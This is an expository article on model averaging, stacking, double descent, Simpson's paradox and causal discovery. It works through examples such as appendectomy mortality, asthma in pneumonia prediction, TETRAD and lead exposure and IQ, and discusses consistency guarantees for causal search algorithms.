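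In a review of model averaging, Fragoso and Louzada (2015) cite a 1994 result by Madigan and Adrian Raftery that averaging predicts better than a single model under a logarithmic score, which rates a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. The proof assumes that outcomes occur with exactly the probabilities that the average assigns to them, so it doesn't guarantee better predictions if the analyst's weights are wrong.

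The two models that predict 40 and 20 show how much error in the weights averaging can tolerate. If the first model is right 60 percent of the time, as its weight implies, predicting the weighted average of 32 gives an average squared error of 121, and predicting 40 gives 185. But if the first model is right 90 percent of the time, predicting 32 gives 97 and predicting 40 gives only 65. The two predictions have equal error at 80 percent, so averaging can still do better when the weights are fairly inaccurate, but it does not always. After an automated search, the weights are especially doubtful because the surviving models are those that happened to fit the sample best. The 1996 paper therefore recommends that analysts measure the errors of the search before they average.

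Averaging has worked well in practice, though not in every case. *Bayesian Model Averaging*, a tutorial that Madigan later wrote with Jennifer Hoeting, Raftery and Chris Volinsky, gives examples in which averaging improved predictions for new cases. In the pneumonia study, Cooper and colleagues tried a plain average of five models. Its error rate at the 20 percent level was 0.3 percent, slightly higher than the network's 0.2 percent on the same patients.

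Model averaging has a deeper problem when none of the candidate models is true, which is normal in data mining. A model's weight then can't be the probability that it is true. As the sample grows, nearly all the weight usually goes to the model closest to the truth, even if a mixture would predict better. Suppose that the outcomes average 31, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the two models still predict 40 and 20. The model that predicts 40 is slightly closer. After 400 cases, the odds in its favor will almost certainly exceed a billion to one, and the averaged prediction will be 40. A mixture with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would have predicted 31.

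Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992, finds such a mixture by choosing the weights that predict best. The analyst sets aside part of the data, fits every model to the rest and records each model's predictions for the cases set aside. The analyst repeats this until every case has been set aside, then finds the weights that bring the combined predictions closest to the actual outcomes. No model has to be true for this to work. But the weights can overfit when there are few cases or many models. And if the weights are positive and sum to one, the combined prediction can't fall outside the range of the models' own predictions, so stacking the oil models would not have produced $13 either.

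### Very large networks

In the 1990s, researchers usually expected a model's error on new cases to follow a U as the model gained parameters, falling while the model was too simple and rising once it had enough parameters to fit chance patterns in its training data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a pattern since found in neural networks, called double descent, in which the error can follow the U at first and then fall again as the network keeps growing. In the second descent, a network may fit its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predict new cases well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

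Linear regression shows how this is possible. With 100 cases and 100 variables, normally only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights may have to be extreme to fit the noise. With 1,000 variables, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and a program can choose the one with the smallest weights. Mathematicians have proved that this choice predicts almost as well as possible under certain conditions on how the variables vary together. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains networks in a similar way, saying that as parameters are added, a larger share of the good fits are "flat", meaning that small changes to the parameters hardly affect the error, and that training finds flat fits more easily. Double descent also occurs in other kinds of model, and physicists and statisticians had seen it about three decades earlier.

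According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is not expected under common practices such as early stopping, which ends training before the fit becomes perfect, and the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a network's complexity. Double descent also generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that overfitting is harmful in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by learning to remove noise, even though their training is a form of regression.

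This later work doesn't change how we should judge the pneumonia network, which had about 600 weights and was far too small to fit all 9,847 training cases exactly. Its designers had also chosen the length of training by checking predictions on part of the training set. But the later work does undermine the habit of judging the risk of overfitting by counting parameters. It makes test sets more important, since a model that fits its training data perfectly may predict new cases well or badly. It also strengthens the 1997 paper's warning about single models, because a network large enough to fit its data perfectly can do so in many ways, and these may disagree about new cases.

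## Why a good prediction can be a bad guide to action

A model can predict new cases well and still be a bad guide to action. The test set used to check its predictions comes from the same process as the training data, but an action may change that process. This is why Glymour and colleagues tell data miners not to confuse conditioning with intervening.

### The gallbladder operations

Their main example comes from a 1995 study by Wen, Hernandez and Naylor of patients in Ontario who had their gallbladders removed by open surgery. Some surgeons also took out the appendix during the operation to prevent appendicitis later. Of the 7,846 patients who had this extra procedure, 21 died in hospital (0.27 percent), compared with 1,394 of the 191,599 who did not have it (0.73 percent). An appendectomy on a patient's record therefore correctly predicts a lower risk of death, but nobody expects removing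 the appendix to help a patient survive the next few days.

To show what could have happened, Glymour and colleagues invented a breakdown by risk that agrees with the real totals:

| Deaths | With appendectomy | Without appendectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 7 of 7,707 (0.09%) | 100 of 164,109 (0.06%) |
| High-risk patients | 14 of 139 (10%) | 1,294 of 27,490 (5%) |
| All patients | 21 of 7,846 (0.27%) | 1,394 of 191,599 (0.73%) |

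The appendectomy group does worse at each level of risk but better overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It arises because surgeons in the invented data rarely add the appendectomy for high-risk patients, who make up 1.8 percent of the appendectomy group and 14.3 percent of the other group.

An analyst who conditions on the appendectomy averages the death rates over the patients who happened to have it. To find out what would happen if surgeons gave it to everyone, the analyst must average over all the patients in the database:

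Conditioning: P(death | appendectomy) = Σ P(death | appendectomy, risk) × P(risk | appendectomy)

Intervening: P(death | do(appendectomy)) = Σ P(death | appendectomy, risk) × P(risk)

Each sum runs over the two risk groups, and "do" marks a variable that somebody sets. High-risk patients make up 13.9 percent of the whole database. With that mix, about 1.5 percent of patients would die with the appendectomy and 0.7 percent without it, so the procedure would double the number of deaths, even though it seemed to save lives.

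This calculation assumes that risk group is the only confounder, meaning that within each group surgeons chose patients for the appendectomy without regard to anything else that affects survival. It also assumes that the risk comes before the operation. If the same counts instead described patients with and without an infection after surgery, an appendectomy might affect survival by causing or preventing infections. Reweighting would then remove that part of its effect, and the original comparison could be the right one. Because the counts are the same in both cases, an analyst needs outside knowledge to tell which one applies.

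Wen and colleagues did not publish enough detail to show whether the reversal occurred. They did find that low-risk patients fared worse with the appendectomy. After using regression to adjust for age, sex, admission status and other variables, they saw no reason to believe in a short-term benefit.

Caruana and colleagues describe a more dangerous case from the pneumonia project. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project's purpose was to decide whom to treat at home, and a hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive. A test set could not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in it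 had received the same care. Logistic regression learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They decided against using the neural network on patients because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

### Inferring causes from independence

In these examples, somebody already knew enough about the causes to see the mistake. Glymour and colleagues think data can sometimes reveal unknown causes if two assumptions hold. Both concern a graph with arrows from each variable to those it directly influences.

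Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent, given its direct causes, of all other variables except its direct and indirect effects. For example, a low barometer reading often comes before a storm, but among days with the same air pressure, the reading doesn't help predict one. The graph has to include every common cause of its variables. If air pressure is missing from the database, it is a latent variable, and the barometer and the storm remain associated although neither influences the other. The 1996 paper warns that data miners can "seldom, if ever" ignore this possibility.

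The second assumption, faithfulness, is that every independence in the population follows from the Markov condition applied to the true graph. It rules out independence that arises because two influences happen to cancel exactly. With both assumptions, an analyst can infer from independence that there is no causal connection.

This often leaves several possible graphs. If A influences B and B influences C, then A and C are independent given B. The same is true if C influences B and B influences A, or if B influences both A and C. These three graphs are equivalent, so observing A, B and C cannot distinguish them. The graph in which A and C both influence B is not equivalent to them, because A and C are then independent until the analyst conditions on B. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) state the general rule in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects Under The k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*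 that two graphs without latent variables are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unconnected variables with arrows into a third.

### Where regression fails

Regression seems to have worked in the surgery study, but Glymour and colleagues give an example in the 1996 paper where it goes wrong however large the sample:

Y = aT + e

X1 = bT + cQ + e1

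X2 = dQ + e2

The database does not record T and Q, and the e terms are independent noise. Neither X1 nor X2 influences Y. Suppose that the four coefficients and all the variances of T, Q and the noise terms equal 1. Then X1 has variance 3 and X2 has variance 2. The covariance of X1 with Y is 1, as is that of X1 with X2, while X2 and Y have a covariance of 0. The regression weights β1 and β2 must therefore satisfy:

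3β1 + β2 = 1

β1 + 2β2 = 0

The solution is β1 = 0.4 and β2 = −0.2. In a large sample both weights will be highly significant, and an analyst who interprets the regression causally will conclude that both variables affect Y.

X1 receives a weight because it shares the cause T with Y. X2 receives one because regression compares cases with the same X1. Of two such cases, the one with the higher X2 probably has a higher Q, and therefore a lower T and a lower Y. These weights give the best possible predictions, reducing the error variance from 2 to 1.6, but they are useless as a guide to action. Setting X1 to a value x means replacing its equation with X1 = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. X1 doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so Y doesn't change.

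TETRAD II, the version of the program that the papers discuss, starts from the independence of X2 and Y. By faithfulness, neither causes the other and they have no common cause, since any of these connections would make them dependent. Suppose that X1 caused Y. The association between X1 and X2 could then be explained in three ways. If X2 caused X1, it would influence Y through X1. If X1 caused X2, it would be a common cause of X2 and Y. If something else caused both X1 and X2, it would also influence Y through X1. In each case X2 and Y would be dependent. Since they are independent, X1 does not cause Y. By the same argument, X1 does not cause X2.

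The data do not determine whether Y causes X1 or the two share a latent cause, and the same is true of X2 and X1. The database therefore cannot show whether changing Y would change X1. The 1996 paper criticizes commercial programs such as LISREL for selecting one model out of an unknown number of equivalent models.

Even the conclusion that X1 does not cause Y depends on faithfulness. Suppose the regression equation were the true causal account, Y = 0.4X1 − 0.2X2 + noise, and each unit of X2 also raised X1 by 0.5. Each unit of X2 would then lower Y by 0.2 directly and raise it by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through X1, so X2 and Y would again be independent. If the variables are normally distributed, this process and the original one produce data with the same distribution, but in this one raising X1 by one unit raises Y by 0.4. Faithfulness rules out the second process on the grounds that exact cancellation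 would be a remarkable coincidence.

### Lead and children's IQ

Both papers apply these ideas to Herbert Needleman's research on lead, which helped persuade the United States to remove lead from gasoline. Needleman measured the lead in children's baby teeth. Scheines (2001), in *Estimating Latent Causal Influences*, gives the details. For their 1985 analysis of verbal IQ, Needleman and his colleagues used stepwise regression to select five of almost 40 other variables: the parent's IQ, the mother's education, the mother's age, the father's age and the number of earlier births. Lead had a weight of −0.143, so one standard deviation more lead went with a verbal IQ 0.143 standard deviations lower. Glymour and colleagues call lead and all five other variables significant, though the father's age was significant only at the 0.1 level.

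Anyone who reads −0.143 as the effect of lead has to assume that the relationships are linear, that the measurements are accurate, and that the other five variables are the right ones to adjust for. Steven Klepper, an economist, kept the linear equation and all six regressors but rejected the assumption of accurate measurement. The mother's years of schooling, for example, are only a rough indication of how stimulating the child's home was. If every variable contains an unknown amount of error, the data do not determine the effect of lead. Klepper could show that the effect was negative only by assuming strict limits on the errors. One limit was that error accounted for no more than about 5 percent of the variance in the father's age, which stood in for whatever it is about fathers that affects IQ. He considered such limits unbelievable and the evidence against lead inconclusive.

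Scheines questioned the choice of regressors. He assumed the Markov condition and faithfulness but allowed for latent common causes. According to TETRAD's analysis of the correlations for 221 children, the parents' ages and the number of earlier births neither influenced verbal IQ directly nor shared a latent cause with it. The mother's age had a correlation of 0.05 with IQ, and the father's had essentially none. Earlier births had a correlation of −0.17, which shrank to −0.114 (with a P-value of 0.1) after adjustment for the mother's education. On this account, stepwise regression had kept the three variables for the same reason that it gives X2 a weight in the 1996 example.

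The real case is less clear than the artificial one. The parents' ages have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, and Needleman's equation gives the mother's age a weight of 0.237 and the father's −0.204. If both ages really had these opposite effects, the effects would nearly cancel, and each age would have a correlation close to zero with IQ. So the near-zero correlations that led TETRAD to discard the ages would also be expected if the ages mattered. And with only 221 children, a correlation must exceed about 0.13 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so a failure to find dependence is weak evidence of independence.

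Scheines then estimated the effect of lead in a model with the three remaining regressors, all measured with error. The model has 13 unknown parameters and only ten variances and covariances to estimate them from, so he needed prior distributions. According to the 1996 and 1997 papers, every parameter had a prior with a mean of zero and a large variance. Scheines, however, describes more specific priors for measurement error, centered on 20 percent of the variance for lead, which was Needleman's best guess, and on 30 percent for the other two regressors. The posterior mean for the effect of lead was −0.215, with a 95 percent interval from −0.420 to −0.038. Given the model and the priors, the probability that lead lowers verbal IQ is therefore more than 97.5 percent.

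The effect remained negative under several other priors. But when Scheines restored the three discarded variables, he got a substantially different posterior, which ranged about as far above zero as below it. He preferred the smaller model and left accounting for the uncertainty about which model was right to later work. The 1997 paper says analysts should reveal this kind of uncertainty, yet it reports only that the probability of harm is "very high". Scheines notes that epidemiologists already accepted that lead harms children, but this dataset supports that view less firmly than the 1997 paper suggests.

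### What a proof of consistency is worth

The proofs behind TETRAD concern samples that grow without bound. In *The Grand Leap*, a review of Glymour's 1993 book, Humphreys and Freedman (1996) objected that the algorithms solve a problem far removed from inferring causes from imperfect data, and that their advocates had no real successes to report. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1997) answered in the same journal with *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*. Scheines also replied to Freedman separately. The opening of that reply is on PhilArchive, and in it he points out that the algorithms can take background knowledge into account, that they return a class of models, and that the book proves them correct under clearly stated assumptions.

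That is a fair answer to the charge that the algorithms infer causes from data alone, but it does not address sample size. Freedman and Humphreys (1999) argued in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* that the theorems have no implications for samples of any realistic size.

The process with cancelling effects shows why this matters. If the direct effect of X2 on Y is changed from −0.2 to −0.19, faithfulness holds, and with unlimited data TETRAD will discover that X2 and Y are dependent. But their correlation is only 0.01. With 10,000 cases, a test at the 0.05 level will miss it about 83 percent of the time, and the program will then conclude that X1 has no effect on Y when the effect is really 0.4. With a million cases, the test would almost certainly detect the correlation, but it would usually miss it if the direct effect were −0.199.

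For any one process that satisfies faithfulness, a large enough sample makes error unlikely, a property called pointwise consistency. Uniform consistency requires a single sample size that is large enough for every such process. Without it, an analyst can't put a limit on the chance of error in the sample at hand. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that no procedure for inferring causal structure is uniformly consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness. Spirtes and Zhang note that this holds even without latent common causes. Scheines and Spirtes, two of the 2003 paper's four authors, had written the 1993 book with Glymour.

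Uniform consistency becomes possible under strong faithfulness, which requires every correlation to be either zero because of the graph or larger than some threshold. A threshold of 0.03 would exclude the process above. But Spirtes and Zhang take the analysis in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler and colleagues, 2012) to indicate that strong faithfulness is probably false when there are many variables. They found a weaker assumption that is still sufficient, though they say it is unclear whether it is much more likely to be true.

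Robins and Wasserman, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, raise a different objection, about how likely it is that two variables have no latent common cause. Suppose that X2 and Y have a correlation of zero in a sample of 10,000. If latent causes could produce any correlation from −1 to 1 with equal probability, this result is about 80 times as likely when the variables are unconnected as when they are connected. That would convince someone who started with even odds. But a social scientist who can think of many possible common causes might start with a probability of one in 1,000 that the variables are unconnected, and the result would raise it to only about 7 percent. The factor of 80 grows with the square root of the sample size, so the social scientist would need about 1.6 million cases to reach even odds.

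Robins and Wasserman prove that data alone cannot identify causal relationships, even under faithfulness, if the probability that there is no latent common cause is small relative to the sample size. They argue that epidemiologists and social scientists believe the probability is that small for their data. If so, observational studies can never reliably establish or exclude small effects. The objection has less force where researchers already know most of the causes, but then they are using background knowledge, as Robins and Wasserman recommend.

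Evidence from applications is mixed. In *An Experiment in Causal Discovery Using a Pneumonia Database*, Spirtes and Cooper ran a causal search on the records of 2,287 pneumonia patients. The program returned nine usable claims, such as that nausea causes vomiting. Five physicians judged these nine pairs of variables and 15 other strongly associated pairs that the program had not selected. A majority judged four of the program's nine pairs to be causal, compared with nine of the other 15, so the program did no better than a simple search for strong associations. However, the physicians often disagreed, which makes their votes a poor standard. Spirtes and Cooper found a modification that would have made the program agree with the physicians, but they based it on the same votes, and only a test on new pairs could show whether it helps. Biologists later had more success. Spirtes and Zhang cite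 work by Maathuis and colleagues in which experiments confirmed some of the causes that such algorithms had inferred.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) argues that pointwise consistency has failed as an incentive to develop good algorithms, because it is too easy to obtain. Greedy equivalence search (GES), an algorithm that improves a graph step by step according to its BIC score, is pointwise consistent. An analyst can therefore run GES alongside any other program, even one that draws arrows at random, and return whichever graph scores better. The combination is also pointwise consistent, although the added program contributes nothing. This weakens the first moral of the 1997 paper, that data miners should prove their procedures consistent. The 2026 article favors uniform consistency, which, unlike pointwise consistency, provides a guarantee for finite samples,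 but only under an assumption such as strong faithfulness. According to the 1997 moral, the conditions of a proof must also be "reasonably thought to apply", and for databases with many variables that is now the harder requirement to meet.
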